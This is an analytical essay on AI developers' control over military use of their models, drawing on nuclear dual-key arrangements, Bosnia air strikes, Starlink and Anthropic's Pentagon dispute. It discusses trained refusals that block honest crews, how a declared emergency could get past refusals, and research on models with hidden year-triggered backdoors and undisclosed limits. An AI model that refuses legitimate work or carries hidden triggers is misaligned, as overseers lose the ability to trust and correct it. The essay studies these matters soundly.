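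The delay might also have saved lives. At about 10:30 the White House received a report of another hijacked aircraft only five to ten miles away, and Cheney again gave permission to shoot. The aircraft was a medical helicopter. Pilots who already had the order might have identified it and held their fire, but nobody can be sure, so advance permission to shoot should not remove the duty to identify the target.

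The Andrews pilots did have permission before they took off, but their case is a poor model of advance authority. Their general had received his instructions through the Secret Service, outside the military chain of command, and Bush and Cheney told the Commission that they had not known about these fighters. For part of the morning, two groups of armed pilots circled the same city under different rules. Eisenhower, by contrast, had read the instructions he gave and knew which commanders had them.

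### The Pentagon's rule for weapons that must react quickly

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, normally requires three of the department's own senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. Nobody has to consult them each time the weapon fires. One of the three at the first stage is the under secretary for research and engineering, the post Michael now holds.

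Some fast defensive systems don't need this senior review. The exemption covers weapons that choose and engage "materiel targets" under an operator's supervision, to protect bases or crewed vehicles from "time-critical or saturation attacks". Materiel means equipment, so the exemption fits incoming missiles and uncrewed drones well. It is less clear whether crewed helicopters flying among the drones would count. The defence must also be local, and Golden Dome's orbiting interceptors probably aren't, so the system might need the full review, which would happen years before any missile was in the air.

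The department must still test the exempt weapons, operators must follow the law of war, and the design must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or request further operator input. The directive does not apply to cyber weapons, where Feaver and Geers expect automation to be hardest to avoid.

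These rules may soon change. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the defence secretary to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026). A week later Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth to ask how the department would reduce the risks of a rapid update if the new version shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement. The update was still pending when Just Security published *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* in late July, and no new text appears to be public as of early December.

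A yearly review is a good idea and might have caught the mistake in Johnson's orders sooner. But when authority is given in advance, most of the protection comes from work done before an attack. If the department relaxes the testing and keeps the exemption for fast defence, nobody will have time to make up for the weaker testing once missiles arrive.

### What this means for a company's consent

A president has a much better claim than a company to be consulted before the armed forces use a weapon, because the president is elected, commands the forces by law, and has a staff to keep communications open. If presidents gave up the right to be consulted when consultation would make a defence impossible, a developer can hardly insist on it. This is close to decisive against giving developers a live veto or requiring the military to consult them during a missile attack.

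Many of Eisenhower's nuclear instructions are less relevant here because they dealt with a president who was dead or out of reach, not one who could answer in five minutes. The rules for air defence and for missile attacks from the sea are the better comparison, because they let commanders act even when they could have called the president.

Presidents also kept considerable control when they let commanders act without asking. They chose the conditions and the commanders, and could change the orders later. A developer that agrees on permitted uses with the Pentagon beforehand has similar influence, though it has no public office to justify it. The Pentagon can accept all of this history and still argue that it should write the conditions alone, because the need to settle them before a crisis doesn't determine who should have a say in them.

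If a contract does contain limits, Eisenhower's instructions suggest how to write an emergency exception to them. Besides requiring a report afterwards, the exception could name the kinds of attack that trigger it and the level of command that may invoke it. For a 90-second attack, the crew would have to hold the authority. That is much further down the chain of command than Eisenhower would have liked, which is another reason to confine the exception to uncrewed weapons. It should lapse once there is time to ask, and it shouldn't cover a staff that has known about a target for three days but raises the problem only ten minutes before the strike.

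The argument from speed does not apply to slower decisions, such as a strike planned over six hours. Even during a nuclear war, Bundy's rules required commanders to try to reach the president if the planned use of nuclear weapons was grave enough. A similar duty to try to reach the developer would add little delay, because the officer could go ahead if nobody answered.

Even when there is time for a call, it is worth making only if the planner could learn something useful. It would be worth taking five minutes to learn that the current version of the model mistakes fuel trucks for missile launchers, because the planner could then have someone check every truck on the list. But if the engineer can only say whether the company likes the strike, having two hours instead of 30 seconds gives the planner no more reason to call.

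## What happened when two parties had to agree

Governments have sometimes gone further than consultation and given a second party the power to block the use of a weapon. Britain and the United States shared control of nuclear missiles this way from 1959 to 1963, and the United Nations and NATO shared control of air power over Bosnia in the 1990s. The United States has also promised to consult allies about using nuclear weapons. That was easier to agree to than a veto, but the United States could also ignore it much more easily.

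### Two keys for one missile

When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the United States had no missile ready on its own soil that could reach Soviet territory. Its new Thor missile could fly 1,500 miles, far enough to reach Soviet territory from England. An agreement signed in February 1958 brought 60 Thors to Britain, each with a 1.44-megaton warhead (Twigge and Scott, *The Other Other Missiles of October*, 2000). Royal Air Force crews operated the missiles, but American officers kept custody of the warheads. According to the Harrington Museum's *Thor in the United Kingdom*, the McMahon Act, the American law on atomic energy, required American custody.

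The agreement made any launch "a matter for joint decision by the two governments". Shortly before the signing, Prime Minister Harold Macmillan had the text changed so that they would decide "in the light of the circumstances at the time". That wording left a good deal open, but launching a missile with an armed warhead physically required an officer from each country. The British officer's key started the launch, and the American officer's key armed the warhead.

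Each government sent orders to its own officer at the same time, the Americans through Strategic Air Command and the British through the Air Ministry and Bomber Command. Neither officer had to telephone the other's capital or persuade anyone.

Britain gained a physical veto over missiles that would make it a target. The government also needed something to show the Labour opposition, which was attacking it for having too little control over American nuclear forces in the country. During the negotiations, the government asked for an extra paragraph that "would at least appear to give the UK some physical control" over missiles on American bases. The United States gained launch sites within range of the Soviet Union, and Britain set aside £10 million to build them.

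The second key added almost nothing to the 15 minutes a Thor missile needed to launch, because crews could prepare the missile before consent was given. One launch officer described crews checking, raising and fuelling the missile before the codes arrived and the officers turned their keys. Crews could also pause the countdown with the missile fuelled and two minutes from launch.

The first plan was to store the warheads centrally and fit them to the missiles in a crisis, which would have been far slower. It would have taken 24 hours from the main missile bases and 57 hours from the airfield at Lakenheath. British intelligence expected only 24 hours' warning of a heavy attack, so officials concluded that Thor without its warheads would be "largely valueless". In May 1960 the two sides decided to leave the warheads on the missiles.

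That decision made the American claim to custody look rather weak. A paper for Secretary of State Christian Herter pointed out that if holding one of the two keys amounted to exclusive custody, Britain could claim it too.

The keys were not foolproof. In 1960 an RAF officer accidentally armed a Thor missile when he leaned on the American keyway. Another remembered finding ways round the dual key as "a game we all played", apparently to fix the faults. Twigge and Scott think a British crew might just possibly have armed a missile without American consent, but they find it almost inconceivable that the one American serviceman at a launch could have overridden the British.

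Nobody ever ordered a Thor launch in war, so the arrangement was never tested in one. But from October 1961 the RAF had to keep at least 65 per cent of the force 15 minutes from launch, and neither government gave up its veto to make that possible. Bomber Command's chief, Sir Kenneth Cross, learned, however, that the Air Ministry was still considering how to "bring the political machinery into line with the readiness of the weapon".

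### A code that only one side holds

In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks, called permissive action links, for American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO. The United States never fitted them to Thor, which was about to leave service. Unlike a pair of keys, the locks depend on a code that comes down the American chain of command, and the host country has no code of its own. They stop an ally from using an American weapon without permission, but they don't stop the United States from using it without the ally's consent. A host can still refuse if its own aircraft and pilots have to carry the bomb, but the lock doesn't give it that power.

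A determined crew might have overpowered the officer at the launch site who held Thor's American key, but they could not have seized a code kept a thousand miles away. During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy and his advisers worried about this kind of unauthorised use of the Jupiter missiles in Turkey.

If a developer had to release a code before each military use of its model, it would have the same position Washington has with a permissive action link, and a stronger one than Britain ever had with Thor. The developer could withhold a weapon that someone else's forces needed, and those forces would have nothing similar to withhold in return.

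### Promises to consult

In the Quebec Agreement of 1943, Britain and the United States promised not to use the atomic bomb against anyone else without each other's consent, which gave Britain a veto over American use. They cancelled that promise in January 1948. In December 1950, during the Korean War, President Truman told reporters that possessing a weapon always implied considering its use, and Prime Minister Clement Attlee flew to Washington. In the communiqué from their meeting, Truman expressed only a "desire" to keep Attlee informed of developments that might lead to the bomb's use.

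Winston Churchill got a stronger public assurance in January 1952 than Attlee had. The communiqué from his talks with Truman said that the use of American bases in Britain in an emergency would be a matter for joint decision "in the light of the circumstances prevailing at the time" (Truman Library, 1952). The Spectator (1952) considered the assurance hardly necessary because Truman had already said as much to Attlee. If so, Truman had gone further in private than in the 1950 communiqué.

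The 1952 understanding still had two large gaps. It covered only the bases in Britain, so Truman did not need British agreement to send bombers from Nebraska. And either government could argue in an emergency that the circumstances left no time for a joint decision.

American planners attached the same kind of condition to consulting Congress. The National Security Council's *Staff Study Prepared by Representatives of the Special Committee* (1952) recommended that the president consult congressional leaders before using atomic weapons, "time permitting". After a surprise attack, he would strike back at once and talk to them as soon as he could. The planners also listed foreign governments he might need to approach, especially those whose bases he could use only with their consent.

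They thought the question would more likely arise from a period of growing tension, which would give departments time to prepare tentative advice, so they didn't expect most decisions to be rushed.

NATO adopted a similar rule at Athens in May 1962. The United States and Britain promised to consult their allies before using nuclear weapons, if time and circumstances allowed. In the guidelines, NATO recognised that there would be very little chance to consult after a Soviet nuclear attack, and more if the Soviet Union attacked with conventional forces.

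### October 1962 and October 1973

Five months after Athens, the Cuban missile crisis showed the allies how far they could rely on such promises. A second test came in October 1973, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, when the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev suggested that he might send troops to Egypt. In response, American officials raised the alert level of their forces around the world, including nuclear forces. The Athens guidelines did not strictly apply to either case, because they covered the use of nuclear weapons and an alert is only preparation. But in both cases an ally could have been drawn into a nuclear war.

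| Who | When | Asked or told |
|---|---|---|
| British intelligence officials visiting Washington | 19 October 1962 | Told about the missiles in Cuba |
| British ambassador | 21 October 1962 | Told about the missiles and the American response |
| French president | 22 October 1962 | Told |
| Canadian prime minister | 22 October 1962, about two hours before Kennedy's broadcast | Told about the blockade, then asked to raise his forces' alert |
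| British ambassador | Early hours of 25 October 1973, after the alert order | Told |
| Other NATO allies | Later on 25 October 1973 | Told |

Kennedy had learned of the missiles on 16 October 1962, so he had six days to consult anyone he liked. But he wanted secrecy so that he could choose his response before the Soviet Union knew he had found them. When Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state, came to Paris to brief the French president, Charles de Gaulle, de Gaulle asked whether he had come to consult or to inform. Acheson said he had come to inform, and de Gaulle supported Kennedy anyway.

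Canada was the exception, because the Americans needed its consent to put Canadian forces on higher alert. In the 1958 agreement behind NORAD, their joint air defence command, the two governments had promised each other the fullest possible consultation. Prime Minister John Diefenbaker resented being told so late and feared provoking the Soviet Union. He held back his formal approval until 24 October, about two days after the request.

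His defence minister, Douglas Harkness, didn't wait for approval and quietly told the armed forces to take most of the steps the higher alert would have required. The delay therefore did less military harm than it might have, but only because Harkness bypassed the prime minister. The general who launched fighters on 11 September 2001 also acted first and left the approval for later.

Cross told an interviewer that during the Cuban crisis he repeatedly tried to reach both the Air Ministry and Strategic Air Command, but nobody answered. He suspected that the Americans' silence was deliberate. One of his senior officers, Stewart Menaul, remembered Bomber Command being in continuous contact with both. Twigge and Scott give both accounts. If Cross was right, the British and American military partners in a dual-key system went through the crisis without speaking to each other.

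Washington had only hours to consult in 1973, whereas Kennedy had had days. Henry Kissinger and other senior officials met late on the evening of 24 October, and the alert order went out about an hour after the meeting began. Kissinger phoned the British ambassador afterwards. The alert included American forces in Britain, which raised the awkward question of whether preparing a base for war counts as using it in an emergency.

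An hour would have been enough to call London. A duty to consult "if time permits" is flawed because the party that would rather not ask also decides whether there is time. A developer with such a clause would be in a much weaker position than Britain, since it probably wouldn't even learn that there was something to consult about. If the clause is worth having at all, it should set a specific threshold, such as a duty to consult about any operation with more than six hours of planning left.

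### Two organisations over Bosnia

In 1993 the UN Security Council declared six besieged places in Bosnia "safe areas", including the town of Srebrenica. Lightly armed peacekeepers went in to deter attacks by Bosnian Serb forces. NATO supplied aircraft that could either give close air support, by hitting forces attacking the peacekeepers, or carry out air strikes against a wider set of targets.

NATO and the UN both had to agree to air strikes in the former Yugoslavia. According to a minister's explanation in Hansard (1994), the record of the British Parliament, either a NATO or a UN commander could request a strike, but both had to approve it. Yasushi Akashi, the UN secretary-general's civilian representative in the region, then had to authorise it. Boulden argues in *NATO and the United Nations During UNPROFOR* (UNPROFOR was the peacekeeping force) that NATO added a layer of political decisions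 as well as aircraft.

A request for close air support had to pass through three headquarters before it reached Akashi, and an officer at any of them could stop it. The Dutch battalion at Srebrenica sent its requests to a regional headquarters in Tuzla, which forwarded them to the Bosnia headquarters in Sarajevo. From there they went to Zagreb, in Croatia, where General Bernard Janvier commanded all UN forces in the region and advised Akashi.

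The fullest account of how this worked is the United Nations' *The fall of Srebrenica* (1999). Kofi Annan, who had been in charge of UN peacekeeping when the town fell, presented it as secretary-general. He includes himself among the officials who were reluctant to use air power, and this partial confession makes the report more believable.

The first request for air support came on 12 March 1994, when a Serb tank was shelling the safe area of Bihac close to French peacekeepers. No aircraft attacked, because the approvals took too long.

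The arrangement worked a month later at Gorazde. American aircraft dropped three bombs on a Serb artillery command post, and the shelling of the town stopped until the next day. But Serb forces soon took about 150 UN personnel hostage and shot down a NATO aircraft. NATO commanders complained that the UN had exposed the pilot by asking for several passes over the target. The head of NATO's Southern Command then said he would approve no more attacks on small battlefield targets, so NATO, like the UN, could refuse a strike.

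By 25 May 1995 the UN and NATO could act quickly. The UN had given both sides around Sarajevo a deadline to silence their heavy weapons, and the Serbs ignored it. Akashi authorised air strikes at 16:20. At 16:33 a NATO officer told him that six aircraft had hit two ammunition bunkers.

The Serbs responded by seizing UN personnel. By the next afternoon they held or had trapped more than 400, and they handcuffed some of them to possible targets. Akashi told his commanders that keeping UN personnel safe now came before carrying out their mandate. *Responsibility of Command* (Bucknam, 2003) explains that governments with peacekeepers in Bosnia strongly opposed bombing because the Serbs could easily retaliate against their troops.

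### Srebrenica, 6 to 11 July 1995

Bosnian Serb forces attacked Srebrenica six weeks later. The Dutch had about 300 infantry soldiers there, and the Serb forces soon held 30 members of the Dutch battalion. The Dutch commander asked for aircraft several times.

| Time | Request | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 6 July, 13:00 to 14:00 | Close air support after tank fire hits an observation post | Tuzla approves, but Sarajevo discourages it because air power is a last resort |
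| 8 July, early afternoon | The same, for the same post | Sarajevo prefers to withdraw the crew, and Serb soldiers take the post at 14:26 |
| 9 July, evening | Sarajevo sends Zagreb a written request with targets | Zagreb keeps it as a standing request and warns the Serbs not to attack a new Dutch blocking position |
| 10 July, about 18:30 to 19:30 | Close air support as Serb infantry approach the town | Tuzla and Sarajevo approve, but Janvier decides to wait for morning |
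| 11 July, 07:45 | Close air support after expected air strikes fail to arrive | The request reaches Zagreb at about 11:00, and Akashi approves it at 12:17 |

The Dutch may have made other requests that left no clear record. The UN counts at least three refusals and possibly five.

On the evening of 10 July, Janvier's staff told him that aircraft could be ready within an hour and could attack at night. He acknowledged that the Serbs had clearly violated his warning, but it was dark, the situation was confused, and he feared hitting the wrong people. Later that evening the Dutch commander sent word that air support would not be useful just then and that he wanted it ready by six the next morning.

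The next morning the Dutch soldiers sat in their bunkers waiting for a massive air strike that they thought would come automatically, while their superiors waited for them to report a new attack and ask for help. The instructions had gone by telephone, and no official record of them exists. When the battalion did send a request, it may have been delayed for half an hour in Tuzla because the form was incomplete or the wrong one, or because the fax line was down.

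NATO's aircraft had been in the air since six o'clock and had to return to Italy for fuel. The Serbs resumed their attack at about 11:00. By 14:07 the Serb flag was flying over a bakery in the town, and at about 14:40 two aircraft dropped two bombs. The Serbs threatened to kill their Dutch prisoners and shell the refugees if the bombing continued. The Dutch defence minister, whose soldiers were close to the targets, asked Akashi to call the aircraft off, and he did. Over the following days Serb forces murdered more than 7,000 men and boys.

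### How much of the delay was procedure

The muddle over the missing form on 11 July probably made little difference. Officials in Zagreb already had the request of 9 July and regarded it as still in force. Janvier and Akashi were waiting for news that the attack had resumed, and having the form would not have changed their decision. Akashi gave his approval 77 minutes after the new attack, and the aircraft needed more than two hours after that.

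Decisions not to act accounted for most of the five days. The first two requests for close air support reached Sarajevo without much trouble, but an officer there judged that conditions weren't yet bad enough. He was Dutch, like the soldiers under fire, so he wasn't neglecting another country's troops. The United Nations later concluded that close air support was clearly justified even under the narrowest reading of the peacekeepers' mandate.

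Annan gives four reasons for the reluctance. Officials thought that bombing would make the UN a party to the war and that they might not be able to stop once they had started. They also feared for the delivery of aid and, with good reason after May, for the peacekeepers' lives.

The procedure did make it easier to refuse requests without anyone answering for it. On 9 July an aide told Akashi that Zagreb had received no request for air support, which was true because officials in Sarajevo had already turned the requests down. The next day an official briefed the Security Council and gave no clear answer when a member asked for a chronology of requests. Nobody at UN headquarters seems to have known about the first refusals. If requests had passed through fewer offices, Akashi or Janvier would have had to refuse them personally.

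Those early refusals may have mattered more than anything on the last morning. Serb documents suggest the attack began with limited aims. Serb officials later told the UN that they decided to take the whole town only when they saw the peacekeepers would not stop them. Still, a few bombs on 6 July might not have saved Srebrenica, since the shelling at Gorazde had resumed within a day.

Many of the decision-makers met again 20 years later. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *International Decision-Making in the Age of Genocide* (2015) reports that they agreed the "cumbersome" dual key had hindered an effective response. But several of them mainly blamed governments that had no serious policy and little will to enforce the one they had announced. Wim Kok, then the Dutch prime minister, said nobody had told him that the United States, Britain and France had decided on an unpublicised pause in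 bombing in June 1995. If the leading NATO powers had already agreed not to bomb, faster UN requests for air strikes would have made less difference.

### The same two keys after London

Ministers from 15 countries met in London on 21 July, and their chairman warned that an attack on Gorazde would meet a "substantial and decisive response". Over the next 11 days NATO decided that air strikes could begin and continue for as long as its commanders and the UN's both thought necessary, first for Gorazde and then for Sarajevo, Tuzla and Bihac. Akashi worried that this made bombing almost automatic. The secretary-general overruled him and gave Janvier the UN's authority to approve strikes, which took civilian officials out of the chain of approval.

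Soldiers now held both keys. On 28 August a mortar round killed 37 people in and around a Sarajevo market. Janvier was away, so his key had passed to General Rupert Smith, the commander in Sarajevo, who had favoured a tougher response since the spring. Smith waited for a group of peacekeepers to leave Serb territory, and misled the Serb commander about his intentions so that they could get out. He then turned his key at about 20:00 without asking his superiors or the countries that had supplied his troops. UN headquarters found out six hours later.

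The bombing began at 03:00 on 30 August, 31 hours after Smith's decision. This was slower than on 11 July, when aircraft arrived less than two and a half hours after Akashi's decision, but the August campaign succeeded where July's two bombs had failed. By August the UN and NATO both wanted to act, they had agreed beforehand what would justify it, and few peacekeepers were left where the Serbs could seize them. NATO flew more than 3,000 sorties, and in mid-September the Serbs agreed to pull their heavy weapons back from Sarajevo.

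The UN lost some control as a result. Akashi told the Bosnian Serb leader, Radovan Karadzic, that UN officials were "not in a position to stop those operations". That wasn't quite the whole truth, because Janvier and his NATO counterpart paused the bombing to negotiate and then restarted it together. But UN headquarters complained that NATO was hitting targets far from Sarajevo without authority, and asked whether it could justify bombing an airfield at Banja Luka. Several days later, 13 cruise missiles hit air defences in the Banja Luka region.

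### When a second consent worked

Shared control caused the least delay when the two parties had made most of their decisions beforehand. The officers at a Thor site knew what order they were waiting for, and so did everyone involved in the air strike of May 1995. The UN and NATO still had to approve that strike, but thirteen minutes was enough because the deadline had already determined when to bomb, which left them little to discuss.

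A developer and an armed force could do the same, but the more precisely they agreed on triggers beforehand, the less seeking consent during a crisis would add.

It also mattered who happened to be on duty. Smith was away when the attack on Srebrenica began, and his chief of staff turned down requests that Smith might have supported. In August Janvier was away, and the key went to Smith. A company's consent would likewise depend on how cautious the staff on duty were, unless its rules left them nothing to decide.

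Above all, the party giving consent had to be able to withstand the consequences. The UN could not convincingly threaten the Serbs while Serb forces could seize its personnel. Moving the peacekeepers out of reach did more to make the dual key usable than any change to the approval procedure.

### An ally has more at stake than a company

Britain had a clear claim to a launch key because a Thor missile fired from England would have drawn a Soviet nuclear strike on the country, and its government answered to the people who lived there. The countries with peacekeepers in Bosnia had a similar claim, since their own soldiers would suffer the consequences of a decision to bomb. Canada could withhold its consent in 1962 because it owned the forces that Washington wanted to put on alert.

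A company has no territory to defend and no army. It might lose customers, staff and its reputation after a mistaken strike, and an enemy might one day attack its data centres. It might also have a few engineers at a military headquarters, as OpenAI's agreement allows. These interests are real, but much smaller than those of a country that could lose a city. If the company refuses and a missile gets through, most of the people killed will not be its employees.

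The UN hesitated partly because it feared for its own people. A company with no one at risk of being taken hostage might judge a request more calmly, but it would have other fears, such as a staff revolt or losing its largest government contract, and these have even less to do with whether a strike is wise.

Allies also have their own means of judging a request. Britain had an intelligence service, secure communications and a military command that could reach its officer at the launch site. The peacekeepers at Srebrenica could see the tanks. The Dutch defence minister asked Akashi to call off the aircraft, saying that his soldiers were too close to the targets. A developer could sometimes give an equally specific reason, such as that its model confuses two kinds of vehicle in poor light. That would be a good reason for a commander to listen, but it would not entitle the developer to a veto.

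## Whether a developer can stop or change a model in use

Britain could block a Thor missile launch because a British officer held one of the keys. Whether an AI developer can similarly block the use of its model depends mostly on who runs the computers.

A trained model is a large file of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds to a request. Whoever runs the computers holding that file decides who may use the model, which filters check the requests and when a newer model replaces it. A developer's control can therefore range from nearly complete to none, depending on who runs those computers, even if the contracts forbid the same uses.

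### Four ways to supply a model

The table shows who usually holds each power. The times are rough estimates, and a contract can change some of the entries.

| How the developer supplies the model | Who can see prompts | Who can block a request | Who installs an update | Who can end service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From its own cloud | The developer, unless the contract forbids it | The developer, in under a second | The developer, within hours | The developer, within minutes |
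| Through a government cloud run by a third party | The customer, and sometimes the cloud company | The customer or the cloud company, in under a second | The cloud company, after government tests that may take weeks | The cloud company, within minutes |
| On an isolated classified network | The armed force and its contractor | The armed force or its contractor, in under a second | The armed force or its contractor, after similar tests | The armed force or its contractor, within minutes |
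| As weights, handed over or openly published | Whoever runs the copy | Whoever runs the copy, in under a second | Whoever runs the copy, at any time | Whoever runs the copy, at any time |

OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon comes closest to the first row, because the company runs the safety stack around its models even for classified work. So secrecy alone doesn't exclude a developer. OpenAI also argues that its models can't power fully autonomous weapons from the cloud, because such a weapon would need a copy on board. This is a good argument about a drone that has to keep choosing targets after an enemy jams its radio, but a weaker one about a model in a data centre that picks targets for a hundred drones and sends each one its coordinates before take-off.

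When a cloud company hosts the model for the government, the developer delivers a copy and has little to do with running it. A developer that objects to a use has to persuade the host to switch the model off, or end the licence and perhaps go to court. The host is much better placed than the developer to stop an operation on these systems, though most of the public argument has been about developers.

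An air-gapped network has no connection to the public internet, so the developer can't send commands to a model running on it. Someone has to bring in each new model, and the armed force can keep using the old one for as long as it likes.

An armed force that holds the weights and runs them itself could retrain the model to remove behaviour it dislikes, though it may need the developer's permission. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* finds that the Pentagon needs AI systems it can modify and upgrade, but has a conflicted strategy for acquiring the intellectual property rights. A developer that has published its weights openly can't take them back. Its licence might forbid military use, but the developer would struggle to discover a breach on a secret network, let alone stop one.

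### What Anthropic can do to Claude on a military network

The best evidence about a real deployment comes from Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector. Before he joined the company in 2025, he spent six years at Amazon Web Services overseeing AI deployments for government customers, some on classified systems. AIChief reports that in a sworn declaration he rejected the government's claim that Anthropic could disrupt an operation by switching off or altering Claude. He said that once a contractor is running Claude on an isolated government system, Anthropic loses all access and has no remote kill switch, back door or way to push an unauthorised update.

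Anthropic gave more detail when it challenged the supply chain risk designation in a federal appeals court. Its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) quotes sworn evidence that Anthropic staff "cannot log into a Department system to modify or disable a running model". They also cannot see how the military uses Claude, or operate the software that monitors it.

According to Judge Lin's order for the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the government version of Claude runs with software that records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the software can't block anything. Some safeguards on the commercial version can intervene while a person is using it. If the Pentagon or its contractor keeps the scores, an independent official could use them to find the requests most worth reading.

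Ramasamy works for Anthropic, whose case depended on these facts, but the government had a strong incentive to prove him wrong and didn't. Michael's memorandum had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". Lin found nothing in the record to explain how Anthropic could do that, and the government has since backed away from the claim that the company had back-door access.

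The evidence covers only the deployments that Ramasamy described. Anthropic's lawyers limit their claim to "existing arrangements" on classified systems. If the Pentagon used Claude through Anthropic's own cloud, the company could have much the same control as OpenAI has.

### What the developer decides before delivery

The Pentagon's lawyers also made a better argument to Lin. They said that, whatever the contract allowed, Anthropic could "preemptively and surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model in advance" to suit its own moral and political views. Lawfare describes this as a concern about undisclosed guardrails built into the company's products. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that a federal appeals court found such a fear reasonable in September.

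Anthropic accepts that it can influence how its models behave for military users, though "only prior to operational deployment", and denies that it would abuse this ability. Its lawyers argue that a real saboteur would have signed whatever the Pentagon wanted and then secretly altered the model. That argument is persuasive about a company that wants to do harm, but less reassuring about one that has signed under pressure and sincerely believes that a hidden limit would prevent a wrong.

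Anthropic's better reply is that the government's own testers compare each new model's answers with baseline results and with human answers. Anthropic also cannot secretly add a small patch to a model that has already passed.

Testing is good at finding faults that appear fairly often. If a model wrongly refuses one legitimate request in a thousand, a test of 1,000 realistic prompts has about a 63 per cent chance of revealing at least one wrongful refusal, and a test of 3,000 has about a 95 per cent chance.

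A deliberately hidden limit is much harder to find. In 2024, Anthropic researchers published an experiment in which they trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. A tester who never tried 2024 would have missed the flaws, and standard safety training didn't reliably remove the behaviour.

The armed force can protect itself by refusing a new version and letting crews keep the model they know until its replacement has passed the same tests. Anthropic also suggests that the Pentagon could have used acceptance criteria instead of blacklisting the company. For example, the department could reject any model that refused more than one in ten thousand requests in a secret set of air-defence problems.

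Every developer has this power, including those that accepted the Pentagon's terms. Google promised not to veto lawful decisions, but it still trains each new Gemini model and could in principle hide a limit in it. The government conceded to Lin that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. A contract that allows all lawful uses might give a developer less reason to hide a limit, but it wouldn't make a hidden limit easier to find.

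### Refusals that nobody can lift

During training, developers give a model many examples of requests it should decline and reward it for declining them. The model learns a general tendency to refuse such requests, which is stored in its weights rather than in a separate list of rules that an engineer could edit. The model can therefore refuse a request on an isolated network even though its developer can't see the request or reach the network.

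A trained refusal is a limit fixed in advance, but it works differently from a ban in a contract. An officer can read the ban, ask a lawyer what it means and break it if the alternative is losing a city. If a model refuses a request, the officer can only reword it or use something else. Calling the developer wouldn't help, because nobody there can access the system to change the answer. Refusals are also hard to predict. A model might rank launchers when asked to "prioritise" them but refuse when asked which to "kill" first.

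The model can't check whether an emergency is real. A message saying a missile is 90 seconds away looks the same whether it comes from an air-defence officer, a tester or someone trying to get round a safeguard. If developers train the model to comply whenever a user declares an emergency, anyone can get past its refusals by declaring one. If they train it to ignore such claims, it may refuse to help a crew that is telling the truth. A contract handles this dilemma better, because it can let a commander act on a declared emergency and hold them accountable later if they invented it.

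Developers can remove many unwanted refusals before delivery. Anthropic trains its government models differently from the commercial version that refused some of the public health agency's prompts. For example, it trains them to work with classified material. Testers can find more of the remaining refusals by typing prompts as crews would under stress, with abbreviations and spelling mistakes. They can then report these refusals to the developer months before anyone depends on the answers.

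An armed force that holds the weights, and has the right to change them, could remove refusals itself. Hobbyists have done this to many openly published models by retraining them briefly or editing the weights directly. Such changes can damage a model's other abilities, so the armed force would have to test it again. A trained refusal is therefore a weak barrier against a government that controls the weights and is determined to misuse them. But the same refusal could completely stop an honest crew with 90 seconds to act, because they would have no time to retrain the model.

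### Starlink over Ukraine

The best-known case of a supplier using power over a military operation involves Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's SpaceX. Ukraine's forces have relied on it since 2022. SpaceX decides which areas the network covers, much as a developer controls a model in its own cloud. People often confuse two episodes from 2022.

Ukraine wanted to use SpaceX's Starlink to guide naval drones towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol in Crimea, which Russia has occupied since 2014. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Elon Musk originally said that Musk had told engineers to turn off coverage near the Crimean coast. Isaacson then corrected this, saying that coverage had already been off and that Musk had refused a Ukrainian request to turn it on. Musk said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. He later added that American sanctions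 prevented the company from serving Crimea without government approval.

The other episode was a shut-off of Starlink coverage in September 2022, during Ukraine's counteroffensive. Three people familiar with the command told Reuters that Musk had instructed a senior engineer in California to cut coverage in areas that included Kherson, a region Ukraine was trying to recapture. Reuters reported this in July 2025, and Deccan Herald carried the account as *Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service as Ukraine retook territory* (2025).

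Engineers deactivated at least a hundred Starlink terminals, according to Brovko's summary of the Reuters report for the Ukrainian news site Babel. Semafor's *Musk reportedly limited Ukraine’s Starlink access during 2022 counteroffensive* (2025) reports that troops lost communications, surveillance drones lost their connection and long-range artillery units struggled to aim. The shut-off also disrupted a plan to encircle Russian forces in the town of Beryslav. A SpaceX spokesperson called the reporting inaccurate without identifying an error.

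If the report is right, Kherson is the more serious case, because SpaceX took away a service that troops were already using in battle. That closely resembles what Michael feared, which was losing Claude in the middle of a raid. The Crimea request is more like his account of what Anthropic wanted. An armed force had to ask a company for something during a war, and the company's chief executive refused because of his own view of the risks.

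According to Euromaidan Press' *Musk orders Starlink shutdown near Kherson in 2022*, Musk's reason for the Kherson order was also a fear of escalation, in this case to nuclear war. American officials shared that fear that autumn. But they had intelligence about Russian nuclear forces that a satellite company lacked, and they answered to an elected president, so Musk could have been the wrong person to decide even if he was right about the danger.

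In June 2023 the Pentagon confirmed that it had a contract with SpaceX to provide Starlink service for Ukraine. It withheld the details, so the public can't tell whether SpaceX gave up the right to change coverage during an operation. If it did, another shut-off would breach the contract, and SpaceX might hesitate to anger such an important customer. But its engineers could still cut the service as long as they ran the network. A buyer that wanted more certainty would have to run the controls itself or keep another network ready.

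### Microsoft's review

Microsoft used a similar power more slowly in 2025. On 6 August, The Guardian reported claims that an Israeli military unit was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, to store phone calls intercepted through mass surveillance of Palestinian civilians. Microsoft announced a review on 15 August. Nearly six weeks later, in late September, it disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services.

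Microsoft's president, Smith, explained the decision to employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*. The company's standard terms forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians, but it had also promised not to look at its customers' content. Its investigators therefore relied on Microsoft's own business records, including financial statements and internal messages. They found evidence supporting parts of the story, including details of how much storage the Israeli defence ministry was using in the Netherlands.

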